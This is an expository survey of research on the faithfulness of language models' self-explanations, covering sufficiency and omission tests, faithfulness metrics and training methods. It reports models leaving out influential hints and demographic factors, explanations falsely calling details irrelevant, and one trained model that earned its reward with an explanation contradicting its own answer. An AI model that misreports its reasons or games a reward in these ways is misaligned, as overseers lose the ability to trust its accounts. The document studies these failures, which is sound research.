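When the match was measured by the similarity of the texts' numerical representations, the models' own selections had negative gaps, meaning that the sentences a model left out reproduced its output better than the ones it chose. Random selections also had negative gaps, which may be partly because more sentences were left out than chosen, since choosing two sentences out of twenty leaves eighteen. But the paper's own selection method had positive gaps, so better selections were available. This fits a 2024 finding, cited in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), that feature attributions are more faithful than explanations obtained by prompting.

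These tests don't work for free-text explanations, because a sentence such as "The applicant's finances are strong enough to outweigh the risk" doesn't identify words in the application to keep or delete. Replacing the application with the explanation doesn't solve the problem either. If the explanation includes "so the loan should be approved", the model can repeat the verdict without any other information.

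### Sufficiency for free-text explanations

Researchers have instead tested free text in two indirect ways. Targeted tests, such as the one with inserted words, plant something in the input and, if it changes the answer, check whether the explanation mentions it. The planted item can also be a hint, as when a researcher asks whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) equals 3 or 6 and suggests that the answer is 3. Attribution tests, such as the one in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025), score how much each part of the input influenced the answer, do the same for the explanation, and compare the two sets of scores.

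In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) try to test the sufficiency of free-text explanations more directly. They point out that targeted tests detect failures only for features that someone thought to plant, and that attribution tests don't assess the meaning of the explanation's text. For example, the debt-to-income ratio could strongly influence both a loan decision and its explanation. The two sets of attribution scores would then agree, even if the explanation stated the ratio's effect backwards.

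For feature attributions, a sufficiency test looks at other inputs with the same selected features. Nguyen and colleagues look instead at other inputs that "could have the same explanation", which makes sense for any kind of explanation, including a paragraph of reasoning. Let x be the original input, e the explanation, y the output, and x′ an alternative input. The condition can take this form:

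p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x′) p(x′ | e)

The left side is the model's distribution of outputs for the original input. The right side is its average distribution over the alternatives, weighted by how likely each one is given the explanation. For a deterministic model, the two sides match only if every alternative with nonzero weight leads to the original output. For a language model that approves an application nine times out of ten, they match if it also approves the alternatives nine times out of ten on average. So an explanation can be sufficient even if the model's answers vary between runs, which is impossible under the strict logical definition.

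The weights p(x′ | e) depend on how common each input is. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the model's output is not constant given an explanation, that explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

The loan rule (a high income and low debt, or a guarantor) shows that sufficiency depends on the population. In the coin-flip population, the model approves a high earner with probability 3/4, so the explanation "the income is high" is insufficient. If high earners in this bank's area always have low debt, the model approves all of them, and the same explanation is sufficient.

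If high earners always had high debt instead, the probability would be 1/2, because the decision would depend entirely on the guarantor. More generally, when only some of the inputs that fit an explanation lead to the original output, the explanation is sufficient if the distribution puts all its weight on those inputs and insufficient if it puts any weight on the rest.

"The applicant has a guarantor" is a logically sufficient explanation, so it holds under any distribution. But language models' explanations will rarely meet this standard.

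For a bank's loan model, the bank's past applicants are an obvious candidate for the distribution. It is much less clear what pool of prompts to draw from when a chatbot's explanation is that a client "seems anxious about retirement".

### Letting the model write the alternatives

Nguyen and colleagues' answer is to have the language model itself write the alternative inputs. They call an explanation that passes "self-consistently sufficient", and they call the resulting score SCSuff. The procedure has four steps:

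1. The model answers the original prompt, and explains its answer.
2. The model receives the explanation and writes other inputs that would fit it.
3. The model answers each of these new inputs.
4. The researchers compare the new distribution of outputs with the original one.

Suppose a language model has learned the loan rule, approves an application, and explains that the income is high. Asked for other applications that fit this explanation, it writes eight, all with high incomes but with differing debts and guarantors. If it approves six of them, its approval rate has fallen from 100% to 75%. SCSuff makes the comparison with a measure from information theory. One common measure of this kind is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions p and q are the same and grows as they differ:

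D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p is the original distribution and q is the new one. The divergence is log₂(1 / 0.75), or about 0.415 bits. If the model had explained its decision by citing the guarantor, it would have approved all the alternatives and the divergence would be 0.

Nguyen and colleagues found in their experiments that language models' explanations were generally insufficient. The sufficiency scores correlated only weakly with the model's size, its accuracy or the entropy of its outputs. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Sufficiency is Relative*, described the scores as "uncorrelated" with these properties. In both versions, larger or more accurate models did not reliably give more sufficient explanations.

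The researchers could also predict whether an explanation would have one of the highest or lowest scores from the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) at the final piece of text. If this holds up, this method could help flag insufficient explanations without generating and answering new inputs. However, telling the best explanations from the worst is easier than ranking those in between.

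These findings can be trusted only if a model's own generator supplies fair alternatives, but the generator may have learned false associations about the world. A model that associates high incomes with low debts would write alternatives in which every high earner has low debt, approve every applicant, and give "the income is high" a perfect sufficiency score. At a bank where many high earners are deeply in debt, that explanation would be much less useful to an applicant than the score suggests.

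Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the setting favours the model. The same model writes the explanation and fills in whatever the explanation leaves unsaid, so assumptions that a human reader wouldn't share matter less. This makes a low score more informative than a high one. If the model doesn't recover its answer from its own explanation, even when it supplies the missing context, a reader with different assumptions will probably do no better.

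However, the setting is only favourable if the generator interprets its explanation correctly and writes realistic inputs. Otherwise, an explanation that works well on realistic cases could get a low score. The best evidence against this worry is that SCSuff agreed with targeted tests where those tests apply. This suggests that the low scores reflect real omissions, at least when researchers planted the omitted feature.

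A score can also be misleadingly high if the explanation repeats the entire application, which leaves the generator almost nothing to vary. The same can happen if the explanation states the verdict, because the generator can then write applications that deserve approval whatever reasons the explanation gives. Anyone using the score would need to check for both.

The idea of inputs that "could have the same explanation" is also ambiguous. In the case of the sentiment classifier whose explainer highlights a comma whenever the verdict is positive, every text that would get this explanation is positive, so the comma is sufficient in one sense. But many texts that contain a comma are negative, so it is useless in the ordinary sense. A generator given the explanation but not the explainer's rule would write texts with commas and mixed sentiments, and the comma would rightly score badly. A language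 model working from its own explanation might sometimes apply the rule and write only positive texts, in which case the comma would score well.

Even so, the model's generator is not generally a worse choice than the alternatives, because the theorem implies that every test of this kind has to assume some distribution, whether or not it states one. A bank with its own records could rerun the test with real applications to see whether the model's assumptions about applicants had affected the score.

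### Testing named factors one at a time

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY avoided generated inputs by restricting the explanations much more tightly. They gave language models two tasks. In the first, the model read the profiles of 100 invented clients, each with 18 fields such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors for each client. In the second, it rated the risk of 100 chatbot prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (critical). Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity, requests for illegal advice and jailbreak attempts, which try to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules.

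With each decision, the model ranked the three factors that had influenced it most, choosing from a fixed list of field names or risk categories. The fixed list made the explanations testable. When models could name the factors in their own words, asking the same question again changed the text at about nine in ten positions, though some of those changes were only paraphrases. With the list, about a quarter of positions changed. The instructions told the models to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether the factor would determine the outcome if it were the only one known. A misunderstanding of "influence" is therefore unlikely to explain a poor result.

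Those two questions correspond to the scores that the researchers then calculated for each factor f:

necessity(f) = share of runs in which changing f changes the output

sufficiency(f) = share of runs in which keeping f, and removing the other changeable information, preserves the output

They measured the necessity of a client field by replacing its value with the most different valid one, for instance by moving an income from one end of the scale to the other. They measured its sufficiency by keeping it and replacing the other 17 fields with "unknown", leaving the list of advisors in place. For the risky prompts, they measured a passage's necessity by deleting it, and its sufficiency by keeping only that passage and the ordinary request. Each score comes from three runs, with the models set to minimise randomness.

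The researchers tested eight model settings, four of which were GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. They used a rank correlation to compare the order in which a model named its three factors with the order of the factors' scores. The correlation is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With three factors and no ties, it is 0.5 when the orders differ only by a swap of two neighbours, and it averages 0 for random orders.

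| Model setting | Advisors: necessity | Advisors: sufficiency | Risky prompts: necessity | Risky prompts: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
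| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

So the order carries some information, but less than a reader would probably assume. In three of the four columns, the average is below what a correct ranking would get with two neighbours swapped. The best model also differs between columns. Sonnet 5 has the highest correlation with necessity for advisors, but a mediocre one with sufficiency for the same decisions. The same three factors often rank differently by necessity than by sufficiency. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 for advisors, depending on the model, and from 0.38 to 0.87 for risky prompts.

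A model can rank the three factors it cites correctly and still omit a stronger one. Pawar and colleagues therefore measured how often at least one uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited one. For advisors, this happened in 57.6% of responses when factors were scored by necessity and 58.1% when they were scored by sufficiency. For risky prompts, the rates were 25.8% and 8.9%.

If a model picked three of the 18 client fields at random and no scores tied, its omission rate would be close to 100%, because it would almost never pick the top three. The models did considerably better. The rates are lower for risky prompts partly because there are fewer passages to choose from. When a prompt has only three risky passages, a model that cites all three leaves nothing out. Chance also inflates the advisor rates somewhat, because the comparison always uses the highest-scoring of the 15 uncited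 fields, and with only three runs for each field, one of them can easily get a high score by luck.

The same problem affects the average scores. The best uncited field had a mean sufficiency of 0.492, higher than any of the three cited positions. But the three cited fields averaged 0.264, and the three best uncited fields 0.261. The researchers chose the uncited fields for their high scores, which biases the comparison towards those fields, so a tie is a fairly good result for the explanations. Still, 0.264 is a low score. When given one field it had called important and nothing else about the client, the model chose the same advisor only about a quarter of the time.

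Across all the clients, the fields that models cited most often generally had the highest necessity and sufficiency scores (correlations of 0.903 and 0.808). For risky prompts, the correlations were weaker, at 0.690 and 0.500. Models cited jailbreak attempts, when present, more often than any other category, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the risk score. This may be because a jailbreak attempt is the most striking thing in a prompt. A reviewer who relied on the explanations to learn what drives the risk scores would be misled.

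More reasoning seems to help models choose which factors to cite. As Pawar and colleagues increased GPT-5.4's reasoning from none to low, medium and high, the share of advisor responses that omitted a more sufficient field fell from 76% to 60%, 48% and 40%. For risky prompts, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. With 100 cases per setting, the individual steps could be partly noise, but the overall fall is too large to be explained that way. The order of the cited factors didn't improve as steadily, as the table shows.

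The improvement might occur because, with more reasoning, GPT-5.4 describes its decisions better, or because its decisions depend more on the obvious fields, which it would name anyway. These results can't distinguish between the two possibilities. They also don't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' finding about size and accuracy, because Pawar and colleagues varied how much one model reasoned and had it choose factors from a list.

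The researchers also tried to improve the explanations with four prompts that made the model check its own account, for example by imagining altered inputs or by criticising and revising a first draft. None consistently improved the match between the ranking and the necessity scores.

### Masking 17 of 18 fields

The sufficiency score for advisors comes from a strange client profile, in which one field has a value and 17 are marked "unknown". Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in 2021 that removing features creates inputs unlike those a model has learned from, and that explanations created or evaluated this way are unreliable. *ICE* (2026) similarly notes that deleting words can worsen even a prediction that never depended on them. A model that recommends a different advisor for the masked profile may be reacting to the missing data itself rather than to the loss of particular facts about the client.

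When Pawar and colleagues measured necessity, they preferred to swap a field's value for a different valid one, because writing "unknown" might itself affect the recommendation. They compared both methods on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Swapping values gave average necessity scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 for the first, second and third cited fields, and writing "unknown" gave 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254. Scores were lower with "unknown", but they fell from the first field to the third with both methods.

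Testing with gentler changes affected the scores more. When the researchers moved values only one step along their scale, the first cited field's necessity fell from 0.573 to 0.412, though on a different subset of clients. For risky prompts, the first factor's score was 0.706 when they replaced a passage with one from another risk category, but 0.311 when they reworded it within the same category. Rewording also made the scores for the three factors nearly equal. The lower score is reassuring, since rewording a threat shouldn't matter much, but the models still changed their risk score in almost a third of runs. The necessity scores therefore probably partly reflect the models' sensitivity to wording, which Herrewijnen and colleagues consider a general obstacle to such tests.

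These checks support the necessity scores more than the sufficiency scores. They show that the pattern holds when one field is changed to "unknown", which is only weak evidence that it holds when 17 are. Pawar and colleagues respond to concerns about the sufficiency test by saying that they measure sufficiency relative to a fixed context, which is the list of advisors for clients and the ordinary request for prompts. This clarifies what the score means, but the profile is still unusual. In the terms of Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, the test assumes a distribution in which every client has 17 blank fields.

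With 17 of the 18 fields masked, the model probably falls back on a default. If it tends to recommend a certain generalist when a profile contains little information, then almost any field will look sufficient for clients who originally got that advisor, including fields the model doesn't use. A run with all 18 fields masked would show how often this happens. Filling the 17 fields with values from other clients, as SHAP does, would avoid blank profiles but create some odd combinations.

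Masking affects the risky prompts much less, because an ordinary request followed by one risky passage is a natural prompt. The models also did better on them, with an average sufficiency correlation of 0.580, compared with 0.354 for advisors. Masking might have lowered the advisor results, but the two tasks also differ in the number of factors to choose from, so the comparison doesn't show whether it did.

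A separate limitation is that Pawar and colleagues scored each factor alone, and averaged these scores when they compared sets. For example, a loan model might treat any unknown field as a reason to refuse, but approve the full application of someone with a high income, low debt and no guarantor. An explanation that names income and debt is logically sufficient, because the two together guarantee approval. But the model rejects the application if only the income or only the debt is kept, so each factor gets a sufficiency score of 0, the same as the irrelevant postcode. Three cited factors can therefore jointly determine a decision even if each scores low alone. Keeping all three and masking the other 15 would test the explanation as the model gave it.

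## Do self-explanations name everything that influenced the decision?

An explanation can be sufficient but incomplete, like "the applicant has a guarantor" under the bank's loan rule. Measuring completeness directly would require a list of everything that influenced the decision, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Parcalabescu and Frank note in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that the reasoning process behind a model's prediction is usually unknown.

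Researchers get around this by planting or altering a factor themselves, as in the targeted tests described earlier. If that factor changes the output and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete.

### Planted hints and planted words

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted cues that pointed to a wrong answer, and found that chains of thought omitted features that had influenced the model. Using a wrong answer makes the result easier to interpret, because a model that gives it might well have answered correctly without the cue. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and stated their result in the paper's title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

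*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, two open models with 8 billion parameters, on questions with hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The hints always named a wrong answer, and about half of them changed the model's answer. Whether an explanation mentioned the hint was almost uncorrelated with whether the hint had affected the answer (0.04 for Llama and 0.06 for Qwen). Both models' explanations rarely mentioned a hint that had changed the answer.

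Atanasova and colleagues introduced the test with inserted words, known as the counterfactual test, in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They trained a helper model to find insertions that would change another model's answer. The tested models were small and had learned to explain themselves by imitating human-written explanations. For up to 46% of the questions in a dataset, the helper found an insertion that changed the answer but didn't appear in the explanation. Including random insertions raised the maximum to 59%.

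These percentages measure how often a search for an omission succeeded. They depend partly on how often the search found a word that changed the answer, so they don't give the chance that an explanation omits an influential word. Explanations were more likely to omit a word that changed the answer if it was chosen at random than if the helper picked it, perhaps because random words were rare in the dataset.

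### Testing concepts instead of words

Real decisions usually depend on something broader than one word, such as an applicant's gender, which a name, a pronoun or a job title can all convey. Matton and colleagues test whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They change a concept in a question and estimate how much the model's answers shift, then count how often the model's explanations indicate that the concept affected the answer. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between the two. Collecting many answers to every altered question would be slow and expensive, so they fit one statistical model to the whole dataset, which uses data on related concepts to help estimate each concept's effect.

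This design can distinguish large influences from small ones, but a correlation only requires the explanations to cite concepts in proportion to their effects. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the explanations cite them 20%, 10% and 0% of the time. The correlation is 1, although 80% of the explanations omit the concept with the largest effect.

A less demanding requirement is that the model name the factor that mattered most. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes (for a drug, efficacy, adherence, safety and durability). The model also named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni estimated a weight for every attribute from each model's choices on 400 problems, then used the weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems.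 Across eight model settings and three subjects, the weights predicted 80.4% of choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one with the largest estimated contribution only 61.0% of the time.

The 61% probably understates what the models can report. When the weights predicted an option the model didn't choose, the comparison used the attribute that most favoured that option, and there would be little reason to name that attribute when explaining the actual choice. If none of the matches came from those cases, the rate in the remaining cases would be about 76%. The models almost never named an attribute that the researchers had made irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. So models seem able to identify roughly which attributes matter, but often don't name the strongest one, much as Pawar and colleagues found with uncited client fields.

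### Searching for unmentioned influences

In all these designs, someone has to decide which factors to test. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion, automated that choice. They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions, with between 1,336 and 2,500 applications per task. The procedure works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes concepts that might affect them.
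2. For each concept, it writes two versions of an application, one that makes the concept prominent and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision changed, and check whether it changed more often in one direction than chance would explain.
5. Another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the concept. If it does so in more than 30% of the pairs with a changed decision, the researchers drop the concept.

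The concepts that remain are "unverbalized biases". "Bias" here means only a systematic shift, which may or may not be unfair.

In five of the seven models, the procedure found effects of gender on hiring decisions that the models didn't mention, and all these effects favoured women. All the effects of race and ethnicity favoured minority applicants. The procedure also found influences that earlier studies hadn't looked for. Google's two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, favoured candidates who spoke Spanish for a software job that didn't ask for languages. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. A third have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the consistent direction across models and tasks is better evidence than any single result.

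To test the procedure, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to follow a particular bias and either hide it or state it in its reasoning. The procedure found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the stated ones. It missed six hidden biases because the checking model wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias.

Training a model to reason didn't seem to reduce omissions. On the loan task, QwQ-32B left the same number of biases unmentioned as a similar model without that training, though the biases were different.

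A model's reasoning may also omit a lot even when the procedure finds no unmentioned bias, because the procedure drops concepts that the reasoning mentions often enough. If the reasoning mentions gender in 40% of the pairs where gender changed the decision, the procedure drops gender, despite its omission in the other 60%. In practice, most concepts were well above or well below the threshold. A mention in either of the two responses counts for the whole pair. And since the decisions must shift mainly in one direction, the procedure can't detect a factor that helps some applicants and hurts just as many others.

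The check for omissions counts a detail as disclosed even if the explanation mentions it only to deny that it mattered. Responses from Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models' responses did. One race-related concept appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. On the loan task, its responses typically described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the detail did change the decision, that statement is false, and a reader would be worse off than if the response hadn't mentioned it.

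### Copying the input

The counterfactual test has a more basic flaw, which is that a model can pass it every time by repeating its entire input. Siegel and colleagues address this by also counting mentions of words that made no difference. They treat the explanation as a detector of influential words, with two rates:

hit rate h = share of the words that changed the output that the explanation mentions

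false-alarm rate f = share of the other inserted words that the explanation mentions

The counterfactual test, expressed as a score where higher is better, is just the hit rate. Siegel and colleagues propose a measure called phi-CCT, which is the correlation between whether a word changed the output and whether the explanation mentions it. If k is the number of words that changed the output divided by the number that didn't, then

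phi-CCT = √k (h − f) / √[(hk + f)((1 − h)k + 1 − f)]

An earlier version, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), used the size of the change in the model's probabilities, not just whether its answer changed. Those probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT scores across Siegel and colleagues' experiments, so the simpler measure loses little information.

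Suppose a researcher inserts 1,000 words, one at a time, and 20 of them change the model's output. The model explains itself once when told to be concise and once when told to be comprehensive. The last row shows a model that copies its input.

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned (of 20) | Other words mentioned (of 980) | Counterfactual test | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 12 | 98 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
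| Comprehensive | 18 | 490 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Copied input | 20 | 980 | 1.00 | 0 |

(Strictly, the correlation for copied input is undefined, because the explanation mentions every word and there is no variation to correlate. By convention it counts as 0.)

The two measures rank the concise and comprehensive explanations in opposite orders. The comprehensive ones mention six more influential words and 392 more words that had no influence (false alarms). Because influential words are rare here, phi-CCT depends mostly on the false alarms. If 800 of the 1,000 words had changed the output and the hit and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, the comprehensive explanations would have scored slightly higher than the concise ones, at 0.42 to 0.40. The ranking therefore depends partly on which words the researcher inserts. In one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed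 Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer.

Their other measure, F-AUROC, avoids this problem by using only the two rates. It combines explanations of different lengths by plotting each as a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Every model also gets the points (0, 0), for mentioning nothing, and (1, 1), for mentioning everything. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points. In the example, the boundary runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.9) to (1, 1), so the area is

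0.030 + 0.300 + 0.475 = 0.805

A score of 0.5 means the mentions are no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The score would not change if 600 of the words were influential instead of 20, provided the rates stayed the same.

Siegel and colleagues also prove how high a model can score on each measure without conveying any information. They call a measure "α-gameable" if a model can score α even though its mentions are statistically independent of which words mattered. The counterfactual test is 1-gameable on every dataset. A model that answers at random and repeats its input as the explanation gets a perfect score, because its explanations contain every inserted word. CCT and phi-CCT are at most 0-gameable, because independent quantities have no correlation on average. F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable, and 0.5 is its lowest possible value.

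These theorems rule out only strategies that ignore influence altogether. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could still do well by listing influential words without explaining how they affected the answer.

However, an explanation that copies the input is complete, though not sparse. The hit rate directly estimates coverage, at least for the planted words, whereas phi-CCT and F-AUROC combine coverage with selectivity. A higher phi-CCT therefore doesn't show that a model omits less. In the example, the concise explanations score twice as high as the comprehensive ones but omit eight of the 20 influential words, while the comprehensive ones omit two. Readers need the hit rate to judge completeness and the false-alarm rate to detect copying.

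### Do larger models omit less?

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, the smallest with half a billion parameters, on three datasets of everyday reasoning. One dataset asks whether one sentence follows from another, one has multiple-choice questions, and one asks which of two sentences violates common sense. They inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, kept the 5% of insertions that a language model judged most natural, and tested 20,000 filtered insertions on each dataset. Models trained to follow instructions explained themselves under five length settings: "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive", "very comprehensive" and no length instruction.

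Larger models had higher F-AUROC scores within each family, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the underlying questions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models had more hits at the same level of false alarms, so their improvement didn't come only from writing longer explanations. Changing the length instruction mostly moved a model along its own trade-off between hits and false alarms. Instruction training gave control over the amount of detail but didn't clearly improve the trade-off.

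This is good evidence that scale helps on such tasks, but Siegel and colleagues suggest that a capable model could score well without any access to its own decision process. It may solve a common-sense question the way a person would. If it has also learned to write explanations that people find plausible, it will mention the words a person would consider relevant, and these will often be the words that mattered. In support of this, base models that imitated explanations written by people did about as well overall as instruction-trained models that wrote their own.

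If that is right, the trend should weaken when people would disapprove of a model's real reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues' results fit this prediction. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are more capable than most of the 75 models, yet both omitted race and gender from reasoning that those factors had affected. This isn't a direct test, because the two studies measure different things. The commercial models in Siegel and colleagues' study, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are too old to show whether the trend has continued.

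### Passing an omission test

An omission test can prove that an explanation is incomplete, but not that it is complete. Suppose a language model has learned the loan rule, except that a few stray adjectives can also change its decision. A researcher inserts hundreds of adjectives, and the model's explanations mention every one that matters, so the hit rate is 1. But when the model explains the original approval, it may name only the guarantor and leave out the income and the debt. That explanation's coverage is one in three, and the test can't detect this because the researcher never altered any of the three features.

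Altering the features wouldn't necessarily help either. Suppose the applicant has a high income, low debt and no guarantor. Adding a guarantor doesn't change the approval, so the test concludes that the guarantor made no difference, even though having one would now be enough to secure the loan. If the explanation mentions the guarantor, the test counts that as a false alarm. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It affects every test that changes one factor at a time when a decision has more than one sufficient reason.

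The definition of a mention causes further errors. Siegel and colleagues count a mention whenever the explanation contains the inserted word or another form of it, so they miss synonyms and count statements that the word is irrelevant. They tried having a language model judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

Arcuschin and colleagues' search covers many more factors, but only those that a language model proposes after reading 30 applications. Any factor the model omits as irrelevant will go untested, and human auditors could easily dismiss it too. The researchers can add concepts that people suggest, but nobody can know that a list of suggestions is complete.

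Planted factors may also stand out more than ordinary ones, as a remark about a teacher's opinion or an odd adverb does in an exam question. This could make a model more likely to mention them than routine details with the same effect, or more likely to treat them as noise. How often explanations mention planted factors is therefore an uncertain guide to how often they mention factors already in the input.

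### Scoring against a known list

Completeness is much easier to measure when the list of influences exists in advance. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o turn SHAP scores into prose. The scores explained conventional models that predicted, for example, house prices or whether a mushroom was poisonous. For one house, the list GPT-4o had to convey might contain the living area (2,090 square feet, adding $16,382 to the price) and the second floor (983 square feet, adding $16,217).

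A second GPT-4o prompt scored the text for completeness. It gave 0 if any feature was missing, 1 if all the features were present but some value or direction of effect was missing, and 2 if everything was there. Zytek and colleagues tested this grader on 50 texts that people had scored, and it agreed on 48. In both disagreements it gave 1 to a text that people had given 2, so it never scored an incomplete text as complete. But they later attributed low completeness scores on a dataset about malware in PDF files to grader errors.

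With only basic instructions, GPT-4o's texts scored 4.00 out of 4 for completeness (after rescaling) but 0.85 out of 4 for conciseness. Adding one human-written example to the prompt raised conciseness to 3.75 but lowered completeness to 3.51, and using five lowered completeness further, to 3.29. When the single human-written example was combined with three generated examples that had passed the completeness check, completeness rose back to 3.80, with conciseness at 3.73. GPT-4o's texts may therefore have become less complete partly because it imitated incomplete examples, and not only because it wrote less.

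In these texts, GPT-4o describes another model's decision from a supplied list of features, so they are not self-explanations. A full score means only that the text covers that list. Zytek and colleagues include just the features with the largest SHAP scores, so the list loses the additive completeness of the full set and may omit features that mattered.

The scoring method could still work for self-explanations if an analyst listed the influences. For a language model that assesses loans, the analyst could compute SHAP scores, as AlMarri and colleagues did, and grade the model's own explanation against them. Unlike insertion tests, this would test the factors already in the application. The result would depend on the SHAP settings and on the minimum score that counts as an influence.

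### Training models to mention what mattered

Cheah and colleagues trained models directly on the omission test. They insert a word or a hint, check whether the model's answer changes, and have the model explain the new answer. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Half the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them, or never did, would average only 0.5.

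The table shows phi-CCT before and after training for models tested on the same kind of insertion they were trained on. "Same datasets" means unseen questions from the two datasets used in training, and "new datasets" means questions from two others.

| Insertion | Model | Same datasets, before | Same datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
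| Hint | Qwen3 8B | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |

Training with hints carried over to new datasets, and did so very well for Qwen, while training with random words barely carried over. One likely reason is that the hints used the same few sentence patterns across datasets, so a model could learn to mention the teacher or friend in the hint, whereas every random word was different.

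Training on one kind of insertion also did little to improve scores on the other. Cheah and colleagues highlight a score of 0.178 for Llama trained on random words and tested on hints, but their results table lists that score for Llama trained on hints and tested on random words. The score for the setup they describe is 0.057, hardly above the untrained model's 0.038.

A rise in phi-CCT could come from fewer false alarms instead of fewer omissions. But when half the insertions change the answer, a given phi-CCT sets a minimum for the hit rate, which a model reaches if it has no false alarms:

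minimum h = 2φ² / (1 + φ²)

where φ is the phi-CCT. For Llama's 0.664, the minimum is 61%. Before training, the models rarely mentioned hints that had changed their answers, so omissions of hints must have fallen a lot, as Cheah and colleagues also report. For random words, Llama's 0.536 implies a hit rate of at least 45%, but the earlier phi-CCT doesn't reveal what the hit rate was before training, so the fall in omissions is less certain.

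This calculation assumes that the insertions still changed half the answers after training. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the untrained model's answers. They did not repeat this after training, and they caution that the trained model's decisions may have changed. If so, some of the improvement might reflect different decisions rather than better explanations.

An explanation can also earn the full reward without making sense. In one example, a model had to choose what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. It changed its answer to "make sure the directions were accurate" after the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into a different option. After training, the model explained that Remy would give directions quickly, without worrying about whether they were accurate or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicted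 the answer the model had just given, but earned the full reward because it contained the inserted word.

Cheah and colleagues separately trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got better at this but still left influential insertions out of their explanations. A model can therefore fail to mention an influence even when it has learned to detect it.

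Training on the reward also made explanations shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues found no increase in copying from the prompt, but they note that shorter explanations may omit context that a human overseer needs. The reward depends only on the planted factor, so leaving out the other reasons for an answer doesn't lower it. Phi-CCT could therefore rise even as explanations become more complete about planted factors and less complete about everything else.

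## How much does a self-explanation tell a reader about the model?

For an ideal reader, a self-explanation may contain no information at all. Imagine a reader who has the input and the model's weights (the numbers that define it), and who can do any amount of calculation. If the model is deterministic, its output Y is a function of the input X, so this reader has no uncertainty about Y, with or without the explanation E. The mutual information between explanation and output, given the input, is therefore zero:

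H(Y | X) = 0 and H(Y | X, E) = 0

I(E; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, E) = 0

Explanations help real readers because, unlike the ideal reader, they can't compute the model's outputs on every other input. "8,633 is not prime, because it equals 89 × 97" is useful to someone who can multiply but would need a long time to find the factors, even though the number alone determines whether it is prime. Informativeness therefore has to be relative to a reader with limited knowledge and ability to calculate.

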